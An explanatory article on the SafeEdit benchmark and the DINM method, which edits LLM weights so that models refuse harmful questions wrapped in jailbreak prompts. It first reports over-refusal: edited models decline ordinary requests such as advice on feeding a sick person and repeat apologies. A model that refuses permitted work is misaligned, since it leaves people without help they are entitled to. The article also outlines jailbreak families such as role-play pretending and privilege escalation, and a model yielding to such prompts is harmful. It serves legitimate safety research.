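# SafeEdit: a benchmark for making language models safer by editing their weights

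## What SafeEdit tests and how it scores a model

SafeEdit is a benchmark, a fixed set of test inputs with scoring rules, that measures whether a small change to a language model's internal numbers can make the model refuse harmful requests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a group led from Zhejiang University in China, introduced it in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, presented at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The paper also introduced DINM, an editing method that makes such a change from one example. They call this goal detoxification, which in this literature covers every kind of harmful content, from insults to advice on breaking the law. SafeEdit concentrates on harmful questions embedded in text written to defeat a model's safety training.

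### Weights, safety training and editing

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. The model's weights are the numbers that determine this computation. The two models in the original experiments, Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.1, each have about seven billion weights arranged in 32 layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, adds values to those numbers and passes the result to the next layer. Hidden states change with every input, but the weights change only when someone trains or edits the model.

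Developers usually add safety late, after a model has learned to produce fluent text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) they collect prompts with good answers and adjust the weights so that those answers become more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y_1,\dots,y_n$, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to each next token. If some of the pairs match a harmful prompt with a refusal, the model learns to refuse. A few such pairs go a long way: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites work by Federico Bianchi and others in which refusals made up about 5% of the training data and the model then answered about 95% of harmful prompts safely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from two answers to each prompt, one preferred and one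 rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. For safety, the preferred answer is the refusal.

Models trained in these ways refuse most plain harmful requests. They do much worse when the request is placed in an attack prompt, a reusable text with a slot for the question. The text might set up a story or include a claim of special authority. A harmful question inside an attack prompt is called an adversarial query. Before any editing, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, which Meta had trained for safety, answered 84.3% of SafeEdit's test questions safely when they were asked alone, but only 44.4% when the same questions were placed in attack prompts.

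Researchers do not fully agree on why this happens. One reason is that safety training teaches by example and, as Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, often fails on attacks that the examples did not include. Models are also trained to follow instructions and stay in a role, and attack prompts exploit that training to get around refusals. Wang and colleagues, following a 2024 study by Andrew Lee and others, hold that DPO leaves the weights behind toxic text in place and only keeps them from activating, so a new phrasing can activate them again. This is contested. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes an active debate in which some researchers see SFT as a wrapper around capabilities that remain, while others report meaningful changes to the model's internal representations. The case for editing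 relies on the wrapper view, because if the weights behind harmful text survive safety training, it makes sense to alter them directly.

Knowledge editing makes localized changes to a model's weights to enforce a specific behaviour while largely preserving its other abilities, as described in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose own method for secure code is also called SafeEdit but is unrelated. Most early methods edited facts, which suit the technique. A fact has a subject, such as a person or city, whose name appears in the prompt. ROME and MEMIT, two well-known methods, need that name to find the place to edit, and a direct question afterwards shows whether the edit worked. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) observes that most editing methods still target discrete facts and that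 ROME and MEMIT do not carry over directly to detoxification. An adversarial query can run to many sentences with no clear subject, and the harm in an answer comes from its overall meaning rather than from any single word.

### Building the test items

Wang and colleagues started from nine categories of unsafe content: offensiveness, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activity, ethics, privacy, pornography and politics. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a description of each category and asked for 60 different questions that OpenAI's usage policy would stop it from answering, for a total of 540. The questions reflect one company's rules in 2023, as one model applied them. Some categories also identify a harm more clearly than others. The description of the political category, for example, lists views, figures, decisions and events, which are topics more than harms.

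The researchers also gathered 48 attack prompts from websites and recent papers, wrote some by hand, and refined the collection so the prompts would work in all nine categories.

| Family | Prompts | General approach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretending | 38 | Changes the setting, for example to role play or a supposed research experiment, and keeps the request's intention |
| Privilege escalation | 5 | Tries to set the model's restrictions aside directly |
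| Attention shifting | 3 | Turns the request into another kind of task, such as continuing a text or solving a logic problem |
| Emotion control | 2 | Puts emotional pressure on the model |

Nearly four fifths of the 48 attack prompts use some form of pretending. The attack families overlap. For example, the attack in one test item is labeled as text continuation, character role play and research experiment. All the prompts are fixed texts that don't adapt to the model under attack.

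Each adversarial query comes with a safe answer and an unsafe one. To get the safe answers, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the question from each query and instructed it to open with an apology and a refusal, then explain why. They checked these answers with an automatic classifier and corrected by hand any that it flagged. Because the safe answers all came from one instruction, they tend to begin the same way, and a model that imitates them may learn the stock opening as well as the refusal. To get the unsafe answers, the team gave the full adversarial query to text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that mostly complied.

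Because the data includes both answers, it can be used for DPO as well as SFT, and DINM compares the two answers to choose which layer to edit. Every item also contains a harmless instruction and its answer, taken from the evaluation set of the instruction-following project AlpacaEval. An editing method can use this pair to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour during the edit, but the pair is not used in the safety scores.

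The splits keep both questions and attack prompts apart. Each category's 60 questions divide into 30 for training, 20 for validation and 10 for testing. Each split also has 15 attack prompts of its own, and every question in a split meets every attack prompt in that split:

- Training: 30 questions × 9 categories × 15 attack prompts = 4,050 items
- Validation: 20 × 9 × 15 = 2,700 items
- Test: 10 × 9 × 15 = 1,350 items

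The 1,350 test items come from pairing 90 questions with 15 attack prompts, so they are far from independent trials. A method that cannot handle one attack prompt can fail all 90 items that use it. The three splits use 45 of the 48 attack prompts, and Wang and colleagues reserve the other three as out-of-domain attacks.

### From an edited model to a score

For each test item, the evaluator makes a fresh copy of the original model, edits it with that item's adversarial query and answers, and then runs the edited copy on the item's test inputs. A full run produces 1,350 models, each with a single edit.

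SFT and DPO do not fit this procedure because each trains a single model on the training split, which is then tested without further changes. To compare them with editing, Wang and colleagues built an additional test set, SafeEdit_test_ALL, which shares no texts with the examples used for DINM's edits or the training data for SFT and DPO.

The scores need a little notation. Let $q$ be the harmful question, $a$ the attack prompt and $[q,a]$ the two joined together. $f_{\mathcal{W}'}$ is the model after the edit, $C$ is the safety classifier and $\eta$ is its "safe" label. The indicator $\mathbb{I}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. Defense Success is then

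$$\mathrm{DS} = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q,\; a\sim A}\; \mathbb{I}\{C(f_{\mathcal{W}'}([q,a])) = \eta\},$$

the share of edited models that give a safe answer to the very query used to edit them. A high DS means that the edits took hold. It is close to what machine learning calls training accuracy, and it gives no information about any other request.

That is the job of Defense Generalization (DG), which keeps the formula and changes the input. With $q'$ for a different harmful question and $a'$ for a different attack prompt, the four versions are

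$$\mathrm{DG}_{\text{onlyQ}} = \mathbb{E}\; \mathbb{I}\{C(f_{\mathcal{W}'}(q)) = \eta\}$$

$$\mathrm{DG}_{\text{otherA}} = \mathbb{E}\; \mathbb{I}\{C(f_{\mathcal{W}'}([q,a'])) = \eta\}$$

$$\mathrm{DG}_{\text{otherQ}} = \mathbb{E}\; \mathbb{I}\{C(f_{\mathcal{W}'}([q',a])) = \eta\}$$

$$\mathrm{DG}_{\text{otherAQ}} = \mathbb{E}\; \mathbb{I}\{C(f_{\mathcal{W}'}([q',a'])) = \eta\}$$

Test case 19 shows how this works in practice. Its question is where to sell stolen art, and its attack prompt places the question in a fictional scene. The evaluator edits a copy of the model on that combination and then runs five inputs:

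| Score | Question | Attack prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DS | Selling stolen art | The fictional scene |
| DG onlyQ | Selling stolen art | None |
| DG otherA | Selling stolen art | An offer of a reward |
| DG otherQ | Manipulating stock prices | The fictional scene |
| DG otherAQ | Intimidating someone with foul language | An offer of a reward |

The last input has a different question, attack prompt and category from the edit, so it is the hardest test of whether one edit has changed anything general. Its difficulty depends on how varied the substitutes are. The formulas define $a'$ only as another attack prompt from the collection. If the evaluation draws it from the three reserved prompts, as the description of the splits suggests, then DG otherA and DG otherAQ use only three substitute attack prompts, however many test items there are.

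The reported averages are also not all comparable. Wang and colleagues average the four DG scores in their main results, but also include DS in the average when they test DINM's separate components. The same DINM result for LLaMA2-7B-Chat therefore appears as 86.74 in the main results and 88.59 in the component tests.

### The classifier that decides what is safe

All five scores depend on $C$. Wang and colleagues judged the existing options for $C$ inadequate. Public content-moderation services were inaccurate on this material. GPT-4 was expensive, often refused to process risky text, and had trouble with answers that adopt the role or tone requested in an attack prompt but give no forbidden guidance.

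They therefore built their own judge from RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough to run over thousands of answers with little compute. They sampled 200 items from each category, 1,800 in total, and two expert annotators labelled each response safe or unsafe, with a third settling disagreements. They split the labelled data into training, validation and test portions at a ratio of 3:2:1, leaving 300 items for the test. They then fine-tuned a judge model from earlier work on automated attacks, which raised its accuracy on the test portion from 86% to about 97%.

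The classifier's 3% error rate is small next to the differences that SafeEdit usually reports, provided that it holds for edited models. The rate applies to answers like those the annotators labelled, but an edit can make a model write in ways that were rare in that sample. The classifier may also miss the end of a very long answer, because the team fine-tuned it on texts of up to 512 tokens but let DINM's edited models write up to 600. The team also used the same classifier to screen GPT-4's safe answers when building the dataset, so any consistent error it makes could affect both the examples and the scores.

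Some attack prompts cause a model to return nothing. Wang and colleagues treat an empty answer as neutral because it contains nothing toxic but ignores the user and may look like a malfunction. The formulas have only two outcomes, safe and not safe, so it is unclear how a neutral answer is counted in the average.

### Measuring the side effects

A model that refused everything would get perfect safety scores, so SafeEdit includes three other measures. The first is fluency, which is calculated from the n-grams (short runs of consecutive words) in the model's answers to the malicious inputs. Repetition within an answer lowers the score, but varied nonsense could still score well. The second is the share of general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA that the model answers correctly. The third is how well the model summarizes news articles from the XSum dataset, scored with ROUGE-1, which counts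 the words that a model's summary shares with a human-written one.

Wang and colleagues ran TriviaQA and XSum on only one edited version of each model, made with case 19, rather than on all 1,350 edited models. In the main comparison, the figures for lost ability therefore describe a single edit, while the safety figures are averages over the whole test set. Defense Locality, a measure added in 2025, is meant to check directly whether a model still answers everyday requests as it did before the edit, which neither TriviaQA nor XSum does.

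### Uses of the data without editing

Mou and colleagues used about 4,000 pairs of adversarial queries and safe answers from SafeEdit's training split for ordinary safety training instead of editing, and tested the results on other benchmarks. When they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs alone, the rate of successful attacks on one of those benchmarks, WildJailbreak, fell from 18.3% to 0.05%. But the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, fell from 54.5 to 9.3, and manual inspection showed that models trained this way often refused harmless instructions. With LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, attacks succeeded 0.45% of the time and the MMLU score stayed at 53.5. The damage from training on SafeEdit's refusals evidently depends heavily on the training method.

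In another experiment, Mou and colleagues divided the training split's 15 attack prompts into three groups and added one group to the training data each round. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 40% to 32.6%, then 21.7%, then 14.6%. Training on more kinds of attack seems to give wider protection, but each round also added more examples, so the effect of variety is hard to separate from that of quantity.

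In *CAVGAN*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) used SafeEdit's prompts only to test a defense that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They excluded editing methods from the comparison because those methods need both a harmful question and a matching attack prompt in advance. The three models in the study resisted between 11% and 25% of the prompts without the defense and between 76% and 91% with it. However, the share of harmless questions they answered fell from 98% or more to between 91% and 94%. These rates are not comparable with DS because they involve no edit. Attack prompts assembled for the models of 2023 still worked on unprotected versions of Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and a newer Mistral model, all released in 2024.

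## Editing a model with DINM, step by step

DINM, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced with SafeEdit, edits a model using a single test item. It uses the item's two answers to pick a layer, then trains one weight matrix in that layer for ten steps. After the edit, it appends a fixed sentence to every request. The name stands for Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring, after the practice of tracking a patient's nerve function during surgery.

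### Why fact editing needs a subject

Wang and colleagues needed a new way to choose where to edit because the established methods rely on a subject's name. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as the Space Needle, its location and Seattle. To find where GPT-2 XL stores a fact, Meng and colleagues run the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then again with noise added to the tokens of the subject's name. They repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one hidden state to its normal value, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's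 name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

ROME then edits at that same token. Each layer has a feed-forward block, which processes every token separately and contains two main matrices. ROME treats the second one, $W$, as a lookup table in which an incoming vector $k$ selects an outgoing vector $v$. It reads $k_*$ at the last token of the subject's name, searches for a $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new object, and writes the pair into the matrix:

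$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}.$$

Here $C$ summarizes the vectors that usually enter the matrix, and $\Lambda$ is proportional to the gap between $v_*$ and the matrix's current output for $k_*$. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presented MEMIT, which edits thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the model GPT-J). But it still takes its keys from the last token of the subject.

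An adversarial query has no such token. A question about selling stolen art, set in a fictional scene, contains plenty of nouns, but the answer is not a fact about any one of them, so there is no obvious place to add the noise or read $k_*$. An editor could pick a noun anyway, but the change would probably stay tied to that noun and have little effect on other queries. A refusal is also an awkward target, because it runs to several sentences and ROME raises the probability of a short object. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) left ROME and MEMIT out of its comparison on SafeEdit because both methods depend on named entities.

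### Choosing the layer

DINM compares answers instead. Wang and colleagues run an item's safe answer and its unsafe answer through the model, record the hidden states after each layer, and take the layer where the two differ most:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \underset{\ell\in\{1,\dots,L\}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2.$$

$L$ is the number of layers. The double bars with the subscript 2 stand for the L2 distance: square the difference in each position, add up the squares and take the square root. Wang and colleagues call the chosen layer the toxic layer. They edit only the second matrix of its feed-forward block, $W^V$ in

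$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sigma(x^{\top}W^K)\,W^V,$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. This is the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, and it determines what the block adds to the hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat it holds about 45 million weights, less than 1% of the model.

On Mistral-7B-v0.1 the rule picked layer 32, the last one, for all 1,350 test items. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat it picked layer 29 for 1,147 items, layer 30 for 182 and layer 32 for 21. Wang and colleagues suggest that different categories of harm trigger the same region of a model, which would explain why an edit for one category protects against others. They add that Mistral, with its single toxic layer, also generalizes better than LLaMA2, but the two models differ in many other ways.

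A more mundane reason to expect late layers is that each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state's norm (its length as a vector) tends to grow with depth. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, found this growth in seven models, including Llama-2-7B, using a million tokens of Wikipedia text. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B, and Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, describe growth that often spans several orders of magnitude between the input and the final layers.

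DINM's distance makes no correction for this. If two hidden states have the same norm $r$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, the distance between them is

$$2r\sin(\theta/2).$$

If the norm is 5 and the angle is 60 degrees in an early layer, the distance is 5. If the norm is 50 and the angle is only 10 degrees in a late layer, the distance is about 8.7. The rule would choose the late layer even though the two answers point in much more similar directions there. Direction is arguably what matters, because models of this type rescale each hidden state to a roughly standard length before a block processes it. Dividing the distance by the norm, or comparing angles, would remove the bias. Norm growth is probably not the only factor, though, because the rule would then have chosen layer 32, the last layer, most often for LLaMA2, and it chose layer 29 most often.

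The distance also reflects differences between the two answers that have nothing to do with harm. Different models wrote SafeEdit's safe and unsafe answers, so the two differ in style and often in how they begin. Comparing two harmless answers by the same two models would give some idea of how much of the distance is due to harm, and whether the same layers still have the largest distances.

In *DSCD*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also object that DINM's use of one layer for an entire answer is imprecise, because the relevant layer may vary from token to token. Their method adjusts the next-token probabilities as the model writes, without changing its weights. It starts from DINM's toxic layer and, for each token, looks for the layer whose predictions differ most from the toxic layer's.

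They also built a faster version that skips DINM's search and always uses the layer the search picked most often for that model. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, the average of the five safety scores was 65.93 with the search and 62.12 without it. Combining each version with DINM raised the averages to 98.81 and 97.19. The faster version also considered fewer candidates for the other layers it uses, so the search for the toxic layer may account for only part of these gaps. With a fixed layer, nobody has to supply a safe and an unsafe answer to find the toxic layer.

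### Changing the matrix

Once it has a layer, DINM trains the chosen matrix with two losses. Let $X$ be the adversarial query, $Y_{\text{safe}}$ its safe answer and $\mathcal{W}^t$ the model's weights after $t$ steps, of which only the chosen matrix changes. The editing loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_e = -\log P_{\mathcal{W}^t}(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X),$$

the same quantity that SFT minimizes, computed here on one example. The second loss uses the harmless instruction $q_c$ and answer $a_c$ that come with each SafeEdit item:

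$$\mathcal{L}_c = \text{KL}\big(P_{\mathcal{W}^t}(\cdot \mid [q_c; a_c]) \,\Vert\, P_{\mathcal{W}}(\cdot \mid [q_c; a_c])\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the next-token probabilities of the edited model with those of the original model $\mathcal{W}$ on the harmless text. It is zero before the first step, when the two models are identical, and grows if the edit starts to disturb the harmless answer. DINM minimizes the combination

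$$\mathcal{L} = 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_e + \mathcal{L}_c$$

for 10 gradient steps. The learning rate, which controls the size of each step, is $5\times10^{-4}$ for LLaMA2 and $1\times10^{-5}$ for Mistral, a fiftyfold difference.

Apart from the choice of layer, DINM is close to ordinary fine-tuning of one matrix on one example. FT-L, an older baseline, also fine-tunes a single layer, but it limits how far any weight can move instead of using a KL term. Lu and colleagues' ToxEdit trains the same kind of matrix on a harmful prompt and its safe answer, without a KL term. It can omit the term because it edits a copy of the matrix and uses a classifier to send only requests that look harmful through the copy, whereas DINM's edit is always active.

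Training so few weights saves memory. A typical optimizer stores a gradient and two running averages for each weight it trains. That is about 135 million extra numbers for DINM's matrix in LLaMA2 and about 20 billion for SFT on the whole model. DPO usually also needs a second, frozen copy of the model. Wang and colleagues say DINM needs only one example and no separate training run, whereas DPO takes extensive data and computing resources. The saving is largest for a single edit. Dong and colleagues consider DINM inefficient at scale because it has to find a layer and edit again for each new sample.

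### How much the suffix prompt contributes

DINM's last step involves no training. It appends a fixed safety instruction, called the suffix prompt, to every user request, including harmless ones. Wang and colleagues also tested the suffix prompt alone, without the weight change. The averages below cover all five safety scores, including DS.

| Version | LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B-v0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
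| Original model | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Suffix prompt only | 64.75 | 71.64 |
| Full DINM | 88.59 | 96.55 |

The suffix prompt's share of DINM's total gain is therefore

$$\text{LLaMA2:}\quad \frac{64.75-43.7}{88.59-43.7} = \frac{21.05}{44.89} \approx 47\%$$

$$\text{Mistral:}\quad \frac{71.64-46.1}{96.55-46.1} = \frac{25.54}{50.45} \approx 51\%$$

Roughly half of the improvement comes from the suffix prompt, a sentence that anyone could add without changing the weights. Wang and colleagues emphasize how much safety the model loses without the tuning, which is 23.84 points on LLaMA2 and 24.91 on Mistral. These figures are also better estimates of the edit's effect, because they compare DINM with a model that has the same suffix prompt. A comparison with the original model would include the prompt's effect as well.

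The opposite test keeps the edit and removes the suffix prompt. On the hardest score, DG otherAQ, which pairs a new question with a new attack prompt, LLaMA2 falls from 77.54 to 52.17 and Mistral from 93.59 to 60.60. The original LLaMA2 scored 21.15 here, so the edit alone adds about 31 points and the suffix prompt adds another 25. Much of the protection against unfamiliar attacks therefore depends on whoever runs the model continuing to append the suffix prompt, and someone who downloads only the edited weights won't get that part of the protection.

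ToxEdit also relies on a safety prompt placed before the request. When Lu and colleagues removed this prompt from the training data of ToxEdit's classifier on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the average of the four DG scores fell from 98.55 to 88.39, and the score for new questions with the original attack prompt fell from 98.07 to 79.96. The drop comes through the classifier, which DINM does not have.

Removing DINM's KL term changes little, possibly because the term only limits changes to the model's behavior on one harmless answer for ten steps. The model's answers to other harmless requests can still shift.

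### Does it matter which layer DINM edits?

Wang and colleagues conclude that finding the right layer matters most. When they replaced DINM's choice with a random layer, the five-score average fell by 28.67 points on Mistral, from 96.55 to 67.88, and by 8.33 on LLaMA2, from 88.59 to 80.26. But their conclusion does not hold on LLaMA2, where leaving out the tuning lowers the average almost three times as much as choosing a random layer.

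The 28.67-point figure for Mistral appears to measure the gap between editing the last layer, layer 32, and editing the first, because the result Wang and colleagues report for a random layer matches the layer 1 result in their appendix. Editing layer 31 instead of layer 32 lowers the result by 18.98 points. Averaging over many randomly chosen layers would give a better estimate of what the location step adds than this single draw does.

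It helps to compare these edits with the suffix prompt alone, assuming that the layer tests kept the prompt:

| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Five-score average | Difference from suffix prompt alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suffix prompt, no edit | 71.64 | n/a |
| Edit to layer 1 | 67.88 | −3.76 |
| Edit to layer 31 | 77.57 | +5.93 |
| Edit to layer 32 | 96.55 | +24.91 |

The choice of layer matters on Mistral. Editing layer 1 is slightly worse than not editing at all, and editing layer 31 gives less than a quarter of the benefit of editing the neighbouring layer 32. Part of the gap could come from the learning rate, if Wang and colleagues chose it for layer 32 and kept it for the others. On LLaMA2, editing a random layer still gives 15.51 of the 23.84 points that the edit adds to the suffix prompt, or about 65%.

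None of this strongly supports the distance rule. On Mistral the rule picked layer 32 every time, so always editing the last layer would have produced the same models. The last layer may work well because no later layer can alter its output before the model predicts the next token. A better test would use a model where the rule picks different layers for different items. Its choices vary slightly on LLaMA2, where one could compare DINM with editing layer 29 for every item.

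*On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models* finds evidence that an older model, GPT-2 XL, stores toxic memories in a different part of the network, its early feed-forward layers. Editing cut toxic output from 62.86% to 28.61%, but perplexity (higher means less natural text) rose from 78.18 to 106.06. Deletion guided by the located memories balanced toxicity and perplexity better than editing random early layers. The study used innocent-looking prompts rather than requests for harmful advice, so its result is compatible with DINM's, but it makes it less likely that language models in general keep harmful content in late layers.

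## What the published scores show and what they miss

In their 2024 tests, Wang and colleagues found that DINM protected both models better than any other editing method they tried. The table gives the average DG score, which measures safety on requests that differ from the one used in the edit.

| Model | Before editing | Best rival editor | DINM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 43.51 | 74.04 | 86.74 |
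| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 47.30 | 66.12 | 96.84 |

The rivals were three general-purpose editors:

- FT-L fine-tunes a single layer on the edit example.
- MEND uses small auxiliary networks, trained in advance, to turn the gradient from one example into a weight change.
- Ext-Sub compares a well-behaved version of the model with a badly behaved one and subtracts from the weights what it attributes to the bad behaviour.

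FT-L was the strongest rival on LLaMA2, and its separate scores show where DINM's lead comes from.

| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Before editing | FT-L | DINM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DS | 44.44 | 97.70 | 96.02 |
| DG onlyQ | 84.30 | 89.67 | 95.58 |
| DG otherA | 22.00 | 47.48 | 77.28 |
| DG otherQ | 46.59 | 96.53 | 96.55 |
| DG otherAQ | 21.15 | 38.81 | 77.54 |

FT-L's published average of 74.04 is also inconsistent with the others. It is the mean of all five scores, including DS, while the averages for DINM and the original model leave DS out. The mean of FT-L's four DG scores is 68.12, so DINM's lead over FT-L on LLaMA2 is about 18.6 points, not the published 12.7.

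FT-L scores as well as DINM when the attack prompt stays the same and only the question changes (DG otherQ). Nearly all of DINM's advantage is on new attack prompts, where it leads by 30 to 39 points. But the suffix prompt also helps most there. Without it, DINM's DG otherAQ score on LLaMA2 was 52.17. If FT-L ran without such a prompt, DINM's weight change accounts for only about 13 points of its lead on that score.

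Wang and colleagues also found that an edit made with a question from one unsafe category protects the model in the other eight. A region shared by all the categories would explain this, but so would the stock apology that opens SafeEdit's safe answers. A model that had learned to apologize whatever the question would get perfect safety scores in every category, so the scores can't be used to determine whether an edited model has learned anything about harm.

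### The comparison with SFT and DPO

SFT and DPO do not edit the model for a single query, so DS and the DG scores that keep part of an edited query do not apply to them. The comparison with DINM therefore uses a separate test set, SafeEdit_test_ALL, and two scores. DG onlyQ is for unseen questions alone, and DG otherAQ is for unseen questions in unseen attack prompts. DINM edits the model once, with one example, and the edited model then answers the same test inputs as the SFT and DPO models.

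On this set, Wang and colleagues report average scores of 92.20 for DINM and 84.20 for DPO on LLaMA2, and 97.12 for DINM and 93.70 for DPO on Mistral. DINM's results are strong for a method that uses one example. However, DINM also had its suffix prompt, and the comparison would be cleaner if SFT and DPO had the same prompt.

The Mistral comparison is more obviously flawed, because DPO is a weak baseline for general ability there. It cut the model's TriviaQA score from 51.24 to 6.12, so almost any other method would seem to preserve general knowledge well by comparison. On LLaMA2, DPO lowered the score by only about five points, from 55.15 to 50.14, so the collapse on Mistral probably reflects poor training settings more than anything inherent in DPO.

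DINM's LLaMA2 score is uncertain. The appendix to Wang and colleagues' preprint gives an average of 88.23 for what should be the same comparison, with single edits scoring from 84.32 to 92.84 depending on the example used. The appendix also gives different scores for the unedited model, so something besides the choice of example changed between the two tables.

A third set of scores comes from a competition at NLPCC 2024, a conference on natural language processing. Wang's group helped run the competition, which used SafeEdit_test_ALL for the task of detoxifying LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The competition's instructions, which take precedence over the paper where the two differ, list DINM at 93.33 on DG onlyQ and 86.05 on DG otherAQ, an average of 89.69. DPO's average is 84.20, the same as in the paper.

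DINM scores higher than DPO in all three versions, by 8.0, 5.5 and about 4 points. But scores from single edits vary by 8.5 points, more than any of these leads, and the weakest edit does no better than DPO. A developer who edits a model with one example could get a score anywhere in that range.

The competition also tested general ability more widely than the paper did:

| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Original | SFT | DPO | DINM |
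| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DG onlyQ | 84.44 | 91.85 | 91.11 | 93.33 |
| DG otherAQ | 47.41 | 70.74 | 77.28 | 86.05 |
| Fluency on harmful requests | 6.16 | 3.27 | 3.59 | 5.87 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 46.93 | 54.63 | 54.05 | 48.89 |
| TriviaQA | 55.15 | 54.63 | 50.14 | 53.37 |
| XSum | 22.29 | 24.05 | 24.09 | 20.22 |
| MMLU | 38.23 | 41.78 | 42.35 | 43.58 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.22 | 26.69 | 27.90 | 26.54 |

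NLPCC averages all eight rows into one score, which is 47.23 for DINM and 46.31 for DPO. That average is hard to interpret because it gives a fluency score of about 6 the same weight as percentages. On the individual tasks, DPO scores higher on CommonsenseQA, XSum and GSM8K, while DINM scores higher on TriviaQA and MMLU.

### Side effects reported in 2024

Wang and colleagues report that models edited with DINM sometimes repeat sentences or refuse to answer ordinary factual questions. Question-answering and summarization scores also fall. On LLaMA2, the TriviaQA score drops by 1.78 points (about 3%) and the XSum score by 2.07 points (about 9%). Wang and colleagues call the overall effect on general ability "relatively minor".

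The judgement is fair on those two tasks, and the competition's extra tasks seem to support it, since GSM8K falls by less than a point while CommonsenseQA and MMLU rise. But the rises call for caution, because teaching a model to refuse should not teach it academic subjects. MMLU still goes up by more than five points with DINM and by about four with SFT and DPO. The training probably changed how the model formats its answers, and the scores partly measure that.

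The reassuring TriviaQA and XSum scores in the main comparison also deserve less weight because they come from a single edit, made with test case 19, and the appendix gives different scores for that same edit. Neither task resembles what people usually ask a chat model to do. TriviaQA needs only a few correct words, and XSum supplies the article to summarize, so a model could do well on both and still refuse to draft an email.

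Fluency should have caught the repeated sentences, but SafeEdit originally measured it on answers to harmful requests. The score is the entropy of an answer's n-grams:

$$\text{Fluency} = -\sum_k P(k)\log_2 P(k),$$

where $P(k)$ is the share of the answer's n-grams that are the phrase $k$. If an answer contains $N$ different n-grams, once each, its score is $\log_2 N$. Long answers can therefore score higher than short ones even when neither repeats anything. A well-written refusal of 20 words has 19 two-word phrases and scores about 4.2, while a detailed harmful answer might score 7. The low fluency of SFT and DPO in the competition could simply mean that those models refused briefly, which is what they should do.

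### The 2025 re-test

Lu and colleagues tested DINM again for their 2025 paper on ToxEdit and changed what they measured. They moved fluency to harmless requests, where a normal answer is usually longer than a refusal. They also added Defense Locality, which compares the edited model's answer to a harmless request with the original model's answer:

$$\mathrm{DL} = \mathbb{E}_{q_n\sim Q_n}\,\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_{\mathcal{W}'}([S;q_n]),\, f_{\mathcal{W}}([S;q_n])\big).$$

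Here $Q_n$ is a set of harmless requests, $S$ is a safety prompt placed before each one, and Sim is the similarity in meaning between the two answers, as judged by a small language model. A score near 100 means the edit barely changed the answers' meaning. Lu and colleagues argue that harmless instructions are the best place to look for over-refusal because, of all harmless inputs, they are the most similar to those used for editing.

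| DINM on | Average DG | DL | Fluency, before and after | TriviaQA, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 99.40 | 3.92 | 7.89 → 1.20 | 64.83 → 62.98 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 86.74 | 13.55 | 7.66 → 3.43 | 55.15 → 53.37 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.95 | 66.16 | 7.41 → 6.69 | 59.18 → 59.57 |

On LLaMA3, DINM gets almost perfect safety scores and loses less than two points on TriviaQA, but its answers to harmless requests have almost nothing in common with the original model's. Its fluency score of 1.20 corresponds to just over two equally common n-grams ($2^{1.20}$), whereas a score of 7.89 corresponds to about 237. Even a short refusal is more varied than that, so many of DINM's answers must have been repeated text or fragments.

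The examples that Lu and colleagues print are consistent with this. When asked what to feed a sick girlfriend, the edited LLaMA3 apologizes, declines and keeps apologizing. The edited LLaMA2 calls a question about the differences between Python and JavaScript unreasonable. When asked to draw a house using text characters, the edited Mistral model repeats a phrase about being developed by AI.

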